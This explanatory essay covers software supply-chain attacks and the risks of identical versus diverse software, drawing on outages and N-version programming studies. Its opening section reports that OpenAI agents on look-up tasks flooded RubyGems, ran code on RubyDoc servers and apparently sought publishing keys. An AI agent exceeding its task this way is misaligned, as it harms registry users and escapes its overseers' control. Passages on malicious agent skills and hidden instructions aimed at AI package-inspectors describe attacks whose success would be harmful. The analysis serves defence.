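A flaw in RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, was probably present for most of nine years. According to RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), an error in how its servers stored temporary copies of web pages could give one developer's secret publishing key to another person who signed in soon afterwards. Anyone with that key could publish new versions of all the owner's packages, unless the owner had turned on a second check. RubyGems fixed the error on 9 July 2026, three days after a researcher reported it, and cancelled every key of the affected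 type.

RubyGems found no sign of misuse, but its logs cover only a small part of those nine years. Almost every Ruby developer relies on this service, so the flaw weakens the idea that wide use guarantees close examination. AI agents had apparently tried to use the flaw before RubyGems learned of it.

### The RubyGems campaign of May 2026

On 11 and 12 May 2026, automated accounts flooded RubyGems with new packages. The registry suspended new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the attackers compromised no existing packages and that existing users could install and publish as usual.

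The packages puzzled the people who first examined them, because many collected public documents from the websites of British local councils. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) proposed in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents had used the registry to reach the web while working on tasks that involved looking things up online. A separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for published Ruby packages, and the agents found a way to make its servers run their code.

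Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 packages over the two days, and smaller batches later in May and in June. Mend, which helped detect the flood, reports tens of thousands in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. The sources may have used different rules for what to count, or other spam may have arrived at the same time.

The case against OpenAI's agents rested at first on the packages alone. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, which suggests OpenAI but is easy to fake. A detection tool classified a sample of the code as AI-written, but any company's model could have written it. Better evidence came from a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the agents that returned to RubyGems in June opened 49 of the same files as the wiki agents,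 while those in May opened similar files and retrieved them in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison considers this overlap the most convincing evidence (*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026), because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, in a statement that described their tasks as benign and the information as public (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). There is therefore little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's, but the evidence that they tried to steal publishing keys is weaker. Kitts and colleagues inferred the attempt from code in the packages, without access to the agents' reasoning or any record of whether it worked. Willison connects the attempt to the nine-year-old flaw that RubyGems fixed in July. If he is right,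 agents whose task was to look up council documents had found a zero-day in a major registry eight weeks before its maintainers learned of it.

AI agents are not known to have run any of the other attacks described here. ChainDrop and Shai-Hulud spread without human direction, but they were worms, which follow fixed instructions and cannot change their plans as an agent can. The same applies to the automation people used to flood npm with more than 150,000 packages and collect cryptocurrency rewards, which AWS describes in *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. Humans planned the North Korean attacks and deceived human maintainers. AWS says attackers in general now use AI to create convincing code, documentation and false identities, but it does not show that AI played a part in the attacks on debug, chalk or axios.

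### Assistants that choose packages

AI also affects the victims of these attacks, because coding assistants now choose and install many of the packages that developers use. Adebayo reports that Bloom measured this at dozens of large organisations. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and can install close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. A developer who spent ten minutes checking each of 350 packages would need about 58 hours a month. Bloom sells security products and has an interest in reporting large numbers, but even a fifth as many packages would be more than most people check.

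AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In a practice known as slopsquatting, an attacker guesses or observes such a name and publishes malware under it. A developer who follows the recommendation then installs the malware without having mistyped anything. AWS treats this as an emerging technique and gives no figures for how often it succeeds. It works only if an assistant invents the same name repeatedly, because an attacker gains nothing by registering a name that never comes up again. Millions of developers share a few assistants, so one model's repeated mistake could reach many unrelated projects, as a flaw in a shared software component can.

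The packages an AI coding assistant chooses could make software more or less varied. An assistant that always suggests the same well-known package for a job will concentrate the risk further, while one that picks obscure packages will add entry points that nobody has examined. An organisation can limit both effects by letting assistants install only from an approved list.

Agents also have add-ons, often called skills, which people share in public repositories. The security company ESET examined 900,000 of them. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. That is only about one in 300, and some of the rise may come from growth in the total number of skills. But a malicious skill can act with whatever access its user has given the agent. ChainDrop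 also exploited users' trust in their agents by changing the settings of the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot so that it would stay on the machine.

Some organisations use AI to inspect packages before installing them. AWS expects attackers to respond by hiding instructions in packages for the model to approve them. This is a forecast, but it suggests another way many organisations could fail together, if they all use the same model to inspect packages.

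### Waiting before an update

The malicious versions of axios were available for less than three hours, so an organisation that waits a week before installing any new release would have avoided them without knowing about the attack. Some installation tools now offer such a waiting period as a setting, which applies to agents as well as people. SiliconANGLE recommends a stricter form called pinning, in which a project stays on one exact version until someone approves a newer one.

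Waiting works only if somebody finds the malicious code during the wait.

| Incident | Time before discovery | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| debug and chalk, 2025 | About two hours | Yes |
| axios, 2026 | Under three hours | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |
| MALFEX, 2023 to 2026 | Up to three years | No |

*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign of eight malicious npm packages that began in August 2023. Popularity seems to explain part of the pattern in the table. Many people and scanning tools check a package like axios, so they soon find a crude attack on it, while malware in an obscure package can go unnoticed for years. A waiting period therefore gives the least protection for obscure packages, where the danger is greatest according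 to the case against variety.

Attackers can also adapt. AWS has seen packages that are harmless when published but fetch instructions from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can change those instructions months later, making every installed copy malicious at once without a new release. Other attackers split their malware among several packages, each of which looks harmless to a scanner.

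Waiting periods also assume that a release stays the same after it comes out. Until recently, the owner of a Python package could add new files to an old release, so someone who stole the owner's credentials could have poisoned a version that had passed any waiting period years before. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a note by Seth Larson of PyPI reproduced in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no case where anyone had used the loophole.

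The main drawback of waiting is that it delays fixes. A seven-day rule adds seven days to the patch gap, and during Log4Shell that would have left systems open while attackers were scanning the whole internet for them. Organisations can avoid this by exempting security fixes. Suppose an organisation installs 500 updates a year, of which 20 fix vulnerabilities that an attacker could use against it. Delaying all 500 by a week adds 140 days of exposure a year, counting each flaw separately. Installing the 20 fixes immediately avoids those 140 days and still keeps 96% of updates behind the waiting period.

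An attacker with a stolen account can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix to qualify for the exemption, so it is safer to rely on an independent advisory, such as a CVE, than on the maintainer's own announcement. But maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that update would be delayed like any other while attackers worked out the flaw from the public code. As AI makes that work easier, delaying a fix that lacks an advisory becomes riskier.

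### Where attackers enter and how far they spread

The eight MALFEX packages had about 40,000 downloads in three years. Microsoft reports that axios gets over 70 million downloads a week, an average of more than a million every three hours. Many of those would have been older versions or automated repeats, so they are not a count of victims. But the two axios releases probably reached more machines in a morning than MALFEX did in three years.

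Of the arguments against software variety, the incidents best support the one that more components give an attacker more places to enter. Each package that a clinic's website uses has a maintainer whom an attacker can deceive, or a build process that an attacker can corrupt. The clinic can reduce this exposure by using fewer packages.

How far the damage spreads depends on what the victims share. In Log4Shell they shared a component, in SolarWinds a product, and in Shai-Hulud the npm registry's publishing system. A clinic that replaces its records system with a less common one is safer from a malicious update to the old product. But if both products use packages from npm, the change does little to protect the clinic from another worm like Shai-Hulud.

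Human attackers have so far had good reason to target popular packages because, as AWS points out, compromising one like axios gives them access to thousands of organisations at once. But worms can spread to small packages with almost no extra effort. Hundreds of the packages that ChainDrop infected added little to its total downloads, but for the few organisations that use one of them, that package gives an attacker as good a way in as keyv.

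## The case against identical software

Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages because they all relied on one publishing system. Security specialists were worrying about shared weaknesses long before npm existed. In the best-known version of their argument, *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft Windows, which then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, put whole countries at risk. The trade body that published the paper, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned against software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the paper appeared (eWeek, 2006).

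### How shared flaws become a national risk

Electricity, banking, air traffic control and emergency services all depend on networked computers, so an attack on enough computers is an attack on society. Geer and colleagues saw two ways an attack could do that much harm. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it could cascade, with each infected machine infecting others. A government can list its unique systems and pay people to guard them, but it can't do the same for millions of home and office computers, whose owners mostly know little about security.

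A cascade spreads most easily among machines that are alike. The Nimda and Slammer worms moved quickly because the next machine was likely to be running the software they attacked. Patching did not keep up. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many users did not know how to install the fix, and operators of critical systems feared it would break something.

The paper's most useful point is probably that spare machines do not help against a cascade. A backup server protects against random faults because two machines rarely fail by chance at the same time. But if both run the same program, an exploit that works on the first will work on the second. Only a different kind of machine or program protects against that.

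The remaining premises concern Microsoft. Its programs depended closely on one another, and customers had to exchange files with other people who used them, so switching was expensive. Geer and colleagues also thought this integration had made the software bloated. Using a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they concluded that an operating system four to six times larger than its rivals should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This guess is based on size rather than a count of flaws, and it is the weakest step in the argument.

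The case against identical software also mixes two complaints, one about poor design and one about uniformity. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with a critic who thought the real fault was poor design, which the popularity of Windows then magnified. On that view, a well-designed monoculture might be safe. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Geer's answer that an all-Linux world "would be just as bad". Better design would make mass exploits rarer, but each one would still work on nearly every machine.

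### The proposed remedies

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the technical details that rivals needed to build compatible products, and release Office for Linux and Mac as well as Windows. They did not want to split Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies. They also wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them. Their boldest proposal was a rule that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

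They were too optimistic in thinking this cap would solve the monoculture problem. An exploit that takes down half of a country's hospitals is still a disaster. Two years later, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* cited work by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the machines on a network, less than the proposed cap.

No single threshold can suit every worm. A worm grows only if each infected machine infects more than one other before somebody cleans it. If an infected machine tries k others in that time, and a share s of all machines run the vulnerable platform, it infects about k × s machines. A worm with a k of 2 therefore dies out when the platform's share is below 50%, while one with a k of 100 grows at any share above 1%. A cap on the platform's share limits how many machines a fast worm can infect but does not stop it from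 spreading among them.

### A thousand organisations and ten platforms

If a thousand organisations all use one platform, and each year there is a 10% chance of an exploit that works against every user, the expected number of victims is 100 a year. In any given year, though, the actual number is either zero or a thousand.

If the organisations instead divide themselves equally among ten platforms, each with an independent 10% chance of falling in a given year, the expected number of victims is still 100, because each platform has a 10% chance of producing 100 victims. But the chance that all ten platforms fall in the same year is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Even the chance of 500 or more victims is only about 1 in 600. However, the chance that at least one platform falls rises to 65%, the same as for a clinic's ten products with nothing in common.

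An organisation that uses only one of the ten still has a 10% risk. But an organisation that depends on all ten, perhaps with one for email and another for payroll, is harmed if any of them is successfully attacked, so its risk is now 65%.

| | Expected victims a year | Chance that a given organisation is hit | Chance that anyone is hit | Chance that all are hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same platform | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
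| Each uses one of ten platforms | 100 | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| All depend on the same ten platforms | 651 | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The bottom row is the worst on almost every measure, and it fairly describes many real industries. Companies in these industries run the same software, like the clinics that all buy one supplier's bundle, so every exploit works against all of them.

Variety within a system can keep an organisation running if the parts can replace one another. For example, an organisation that can do all its work on any one of ten platforms will stop working only if attackers disable all ten. Variety does not protect the secrecy of the organisation's files, because an attacker needs to breach only one platform that holds a copy.

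A firm with identical computers still has many points of entry, because each employee can make a mistake independently. Geer calculated that in a firm of 5,000 people, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per person gives an even chance that at least one of them will let an infection in. The infection can then spread to the firm's other machines if they are alike.

The example assumes that every platform is equally risky and that their flaws are independent. However, a less examined platform may be riskier, and *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* points out that different products can share vulnerabilities. Ten platforms would also be hard to find. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would put only about a tenth of an organisation's machines at risk from one flaw, but thought it next to impossible to name more than three. Three independent platforms would still cut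 the chance of total failure from 10% to 0.1%.

Attackers can undo some of that benefit by combining exploits for independent flaws. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five different vulnerabilities. A patient attacker can collect exploits for three platforms and use them all on the same day.

### Why simultaneous failures cost more

*Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) examines whether variety that leaves the expected number of victims unchanged is worth paying for only as a kind of insurance. It models a network whose machines can run either of two programs.

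Say that the first program faces a attacks a year and the second faces m × a, counting attacks on flaws that they share in both totals. The network has N machines, a share x of them run the first program, and an attack disables each vulnerable machine with probability q. Multiplying the model's expected failures per attack by the number of attacks gives the expected failures per year:

a × N × q × (x + m × (1 − x))

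If the programs attract equal numbers of attacks, m is 1, the bracket equals 1, and the mix of programs does not affect the total, as in the ten-platform example. If the second program attracts twice as many attacks, an even split produces 1.5 times as many failures as using only the first. Variety can therefore raise the average number of failures if it means adopting a program that attackers attack more often.

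Shared flaws do not change this average, but they make failures more likely to coincide. Chen and colleagues prove that when the two attack rates are comparable, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the mixed network's distribution of losses. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, which studies a related model, finds that even a firm indifferent to risk should prefer variety, because simultaneous failures take longer to repair.

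Suppose a firm's technicians can repair ten machines a day. If 100 machines fail together, the first ten are back after one day and the last ten after ten days, and the firm loses 550 machine-days in all. If the same 100 machines fail in ten separate batches of ten, each batch is back within a day and the firm loses only 100 machine-days. Failing together therefore causes five and a half times as much downtime.

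This argument for variety is strong for machines that do the same job, such as the desktop computers in a call centre, because the rest can carry on when some fail. It is weaker for a clinic that cannot treat anyone unless its records system and its laboratory system are both working.

### Which attacks variety stops

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers. It asked for advice, and Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop with 18 speakers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), classifies each attack by who introduced the weakness it exploits.

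| Type of attack | Who introduced the weakness | Effect of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The person who set up the machine | Harmful: more set-ups to get wrong |
| Technology | The people who wrote the software | Helpful: an exploit works on fewer machines |
| Trust | The person who designed the network | Harmful: more ways to reach a machine that others trust |

The monoculture argument is about technology attacks. A monoculture is safer against configuration attacks, such as those that exploit a service left open by mistake, because experts can work out one secure set-up and copy it to every machine, although any mistake in it is copied too. Trust attacks begin with one machine and use its privileges to reach its neighbours. If the machines in an office trust one another and each has different flaws, the attacker can start with whichever is easiest to break into.

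Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though nobody at the workshop had data on this, and they expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. So they also wanted the Air Force to adopt Windows Vista quickly, because it placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory each time it started. Many exploits work only if code or data is at a particular place in memory, so on a machine with a different layout, such an exploit will probably crash the program instead of taking it over.

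Copies of one program can therefore differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to the user. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture with this kind of automatic variety is a sensible defence. Geer was also pleased with Microsoft's direction and told eWeek that he felt "total vindication".

The method works only with some probability, and a crash is still a failure, so it may not help an air force that needs its computers during a battle. It also does not protect against exploits that do not depend on the memory layout, such as those that take advantage of a badly designed feature.

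Identical copies may have a defensive advantage. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, proposed that copies of one program share the work of monitoring for attacks, so that the first to detect one can alert the others. A warning about one clinic's records system is useful to another clinic only if both run the same system. But the warning and some way of acting on it must reach the other copies before the attack does.

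### The cost of being different

Someone has to look after each additional platform. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two kinds of desktop must watch for two sets of vulnerabilities. For the same reason, Schneier's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) partly took back the position he had signed on to in 2003. He argued that one operating system run by experts is much safer than two run by people who know each one less well. Consistent with this, Chu and Cavusoglu found that firms with fewer vendors had fewer breaches.

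Software variety also has drawbacks outside security. In *Software-Vendor Diversification*, Gong, Liang and Ramasubbu (2023) studied 918 large US firms during the dot-com crash and the global financial crisis. Their results support the idea that having many software vendors makes a firm more rigid in a crisis and hurts its performance.

In *Monoculture* (2003), Geer and Dave Aucsmith debated the costs of software monoculture and diversity. Geer argued that a monoculture takes ever more effort to sustain, and that system administrators' labour is a hidden subsidy to it. Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost too. Airlines standardise their fleets to make maintenance cheaper, he said, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

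The airline comparison supports Aucsmith on what a single company should do, but it is less helpful for a whole country. If one airline's only type of aircraft is grounded, passengers can fly with another airline, unless it flies the same type. Each airline saves money by standardising, and none of them pays for the risk that all will choose the same aircraft. The same is true of hospitals choosing software, which is why Geer and colleagues wanted governments to intervene.

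### What stays the same, and what was never the same

Some uniformity is unavoidable because computers can communicate only if they follow the same standards, such as TCP/IP for network traffic and HTML for web pages. Schneier notes that different programs can implement one standard, which gives some protection. But a flaw in the standard itself will be in every program that follows it correctly. Birman and Schneider were particularly worried about standards that let web pages and email run downloaded code, because these apply to every operating system.

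However, Schneier argued that computers with the same operating system are less alike than identical potatoes, because they have different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and patch levels. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%.

This is a reason to doubt that one exploit would ever take down every Windows machine. An exploit that reached far fewer could still do serious damage, because 1% of the world's computers can include most of the ones that matter on a given day.

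### The CrowdStrike outage

Falcon, a security program made by the US company CrowdStrike, watches for attacks on the computers of large organisations. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a small file to help Falcon recognise a new form of attack. Windows machines that received the file began to crash, even though nobody had attacked them. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company corrected the file 78 minutes later.

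The error was trivial. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file needed Falcon to check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole machine. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it.

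The faulty CrowdStrike Falcon file reached about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks, ports and emergency services also had trouble. Falcon's customers were disproportionately organisations that other people depend on.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the effect on US hospitals. They were already scanning hospital networks from outside for signs of ransomware, and on the day of the outage they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including medical records, imaging and fetal monitoring. The scans cannot establish what went wrong inside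 each hospital, and some of the faults may have had other causes. But the rise was far too large to be a coincidence. In one set of scans, which checked connections to patient records, the number of failures per day rose to 128, from an average of 6.

Repair was slow, as the models of correlated failure suggest, because technicians had to work on each crashed machine by hand and every organisation needed them on the same morning. Most hospital services were back within six hours, but some took more than two days.

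The outage supports the central claim of Geer and colleagues, that shared software can fail everywhere at once. But their cap on operating systems would have helped only a little. Fewer Windows machines would have meant less damage, because Macs and Linux machines did not crash, but the software responsible was far from dominant and little known outside the security industry. A government that wanted to prevent the next such outage would have to examine every program with enough privileges to stop a machine.

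CrowdStrike responded by sending such files to a few machines first, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. It also gave customers some control over when they receive the files. Staged release deliberately leaves machines on different versions for a short time. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, without any customer buying a second product. But staged release also makes the other 99% wait longer for protection against a new attack.

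### A few clouds

Many organisations now rent computing from cloud companies instead of running their own servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to figures from the consultancy Synergy in Al-Eqtisadiah's *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026). *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every public body in Britain depends on the large US providers. If two hospitals use different records systems that run in the same data centre, a failure there can still stop work at both.

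On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and many of its other online services. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American traffic was at its peak. Servers stopped responding under this load.

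The system then automatically moved their traffic to other servers with the same defect, and the extra load spread the failure. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 that spare machines are no protection when they share a flaw.

Staged release did not prevent this outage. The faulty update began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, because the defect appeared only under an unusual load. Differences between machines also helped to hide the defect, which was worse on newer servers with more processing cores than on the less powerful ones that Microsoft's labs had concentrated on.

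Attackers caused few of the year's other large outages. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, mostly blames software bugs, hardware limits and cooling, although drone strikes also knocked out Amazon data centres in the Middle East. In February, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, misread an empty value and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. These accidents are weak evidence of how often an attacker could cause a similar outage, but they give a realistic idea of how many people it would affect.

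Variety causes outages too. A network failure grounded flights across the United States in November 2026, and the technology company L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to a headline that Haranas includes.

*Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for antitrust enforcement and rules that make cloud services work with one another. These resemble the remedies of 2003, but they apply to cloud companies instead of Windows. Compatibility matters because a second provider is of little use to a customer who cannot move to it. A hospital that keeps its email with Microsoft and its patient records with Amazon loses an essential service when either company fails. If it could run both services at either company, it would lose them only when both companies failed. But it would have to pay for spare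 capacity and secure two sets of accounts, and a thief could steal the records from whichever company's systems were easier to break into.

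## Whether different programs have different flaws

In the example of ten platforms, the chance of losing them all is one in ten billion only if their flaws are independent. Engineers have relied on that assumption since the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

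### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Programs had to pass 200 trial tests to enter the main experiment, in which all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson checked the answers against a 28th version that they had good reason to trust.

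The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version failed every time the second did.

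The programs were small, about 1,000 lines at most, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently could overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless. The result is worse for security, because an attacker who finds an input that defeats several versions can send it every time, even if that input is rare in ordinary use.

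### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already supplied an explanation. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, whoever writes the program. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

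chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so the true figure is higher than predicted unless all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose there are just two inputs, which turn up equally often. The easy one defeats 1% of programs and the hard one defeats 19%.

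| | Easy input | Hard input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |

Each program fails 10% of the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together 1% of the time. They actually fail together 1.81% of the time. An attacker who always sends the hard input succeeds against both programs 3.61% of the time.

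Shared failures can also be rarer than independence predicts. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the second team's method makes the first input hard and the second input easy, both programs fail only 1% × 19% = 0.19% of the time, whichever input the attacker sends. Using two teams therefore helps most when they find different inputs difficult.

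### Flaws that operating systems share

Few organisations commission several versions of a program, but organisations can buy different operating systems. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) used the US national vulnerability database to find out how often these systems share flaws. They sorted 1,887 vulnerabilities published between 1994 and September 2010 in 11 operating systems, and counted the flaws shared by each of the 55 possible pairs. They then repeated the count for a server that has no extra applications and that attackers can reach only over a network.

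| Pair | All shared vulnerabilities | Shared on a stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 253 | 81 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 61 | 11 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 53 | 32 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 9 | 3 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems with a common ancestor share many flaws. Windows 2003 had 343 vulnerabilities, and nearly three-quarters of them also affected Windows 2000. Unrelated systems share very few. More than half of the 55 pairs of systems compared had at most one vulnerability in common on a stripped-down server.

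Garcia and colleagues also checked whether a buyer could have picked a good combination of operating systems in advance. Using only data up to 2005, they chose Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Over about the next five years, only one vulnerability affected two of the four. Four copies of Debian would have had nine vulnerabilities, each affecting all four machines.

This is much better than the 1986 experiment would suggest, but the two studies count different things. Knight and Leveson counted inputs that defeated several programs, while Garcia and colleagues counted catalogue entries. Two companies that make the same kind of mistake in separate code will usually get two entries, so the Garcia figures mostly reflect shared code and shared standards, such as a flaw in the design of the internet's TCP protocol that affected nine of the 11 systems. That count is right for an attacker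 with one ready-made exploit, but too low for an AI agent that finds a mistake in one system and then looks for similar mistakes in the others.

Different releases of one system can also have different flaws. Among six releases of Debian and Red Hat, 11 of the 15 pairs shared no vulnerabilities on a stripped-down server, and the other four shared one each. But an organisation that runs old releases for variety also keeps flaws that newer ones have fixed.

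### Making copies of one program differ

A software maker can automatically vary the copies of a single program. The copies still contain the same mistakes because they come from the same source code, but an exploit that works on one copy may not work on the others.

Address randomisation, which helped persuade Birman and Schneider to accept a uniform Air Force desktop, changes where code and data sit in memory. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can vary a program further by reordering functions or substituting equivalent instructions, so that each customer gets a different copy. A third technique runs two differing copies side by side on the same input and stops them if they behave differently. An exploit that relies on a specific memory location will probably take over one copy and crash the other, and this difference reveals the attack.

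| Technique | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Address randomisation | Those that must know where code or data is | Errors of logic; attacks that first trick the program into revealing a position |
| Compiler-made variants | Those built from fragments of one copy's machine code | Errors of logic; attacks that use only the program's normal functions |
| Variants side by side | Those that affect the copies differently | Errors of logic; any other attack that works the same way on every copy |

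An error of logic appears in every copy of a program, however each copy's memory is arranged. If a clinic's records system never checks who is asking for a patient's file, every copy will hand the file over. Comparing two copies running side by side will not raise an alarm, because both will do the same thing. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) states that techniques for varying copies in this way can obscure vulnerabilities but cannot remove them.

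### Variants written by language models

Removing a flaw from some copies of a program requires different source code, which used to mean paying another team to write it. Language models can now write it cheaply, and several groups have tested whether the resulting programs fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, and 48 of these passed the 200 trial tests.

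| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The agents' programs were better on the whole, but their failures were not independent. Among pairs of imperfect programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes much smaller.

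Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But nearly a third of the possible groups failed on at least one input, and an attacker who finds such an input can make the group fail despite the vote.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared model-written programs with human ones on a larger scale. They took three problems from a programming contest site and asked 14 models for 24,800 solutions to each, in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The human solutions came from the site's archive and dated from before programmers commonly used language models. Almeida and colleagues then paired the programs and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed the same test.

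Their measure is the failure rate of single programs divided by the failure rate of pairs. If programs that each fail once in 10,000 tests failed independently, both programs in a pair would fail the same test once in 100 million, a 10,000-fold improvement. The table gives their results for two of the problems, with an added figure for what independent failures would produce.

| Pair | *3n+1* problem, each program failing 1 in 10,000 | *Factovisors* problem, each program failing 1 in 100,000 |
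|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times better | 212 times better |
| Two model-written programs | 3,345 times better | 119 times better |
| One of each | 6,342 times better | 407 times better |
| Independent programs | 10,000 times better | 100,000 times better |

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one worked best on both problems, as Littlewood and Miller's model would predict if people and AI models find different things hard. On *3n+1*, about three-quarters of the tests caused about 43% of the human programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models. On the third problem, people did well and AI models did badly, perhaps because the AI models got the output format wrong. In some groups of programs, mixed pairs did better than they would have if their programs failed independently, but on *Factovisors* they did more than 200 times worse than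 that.

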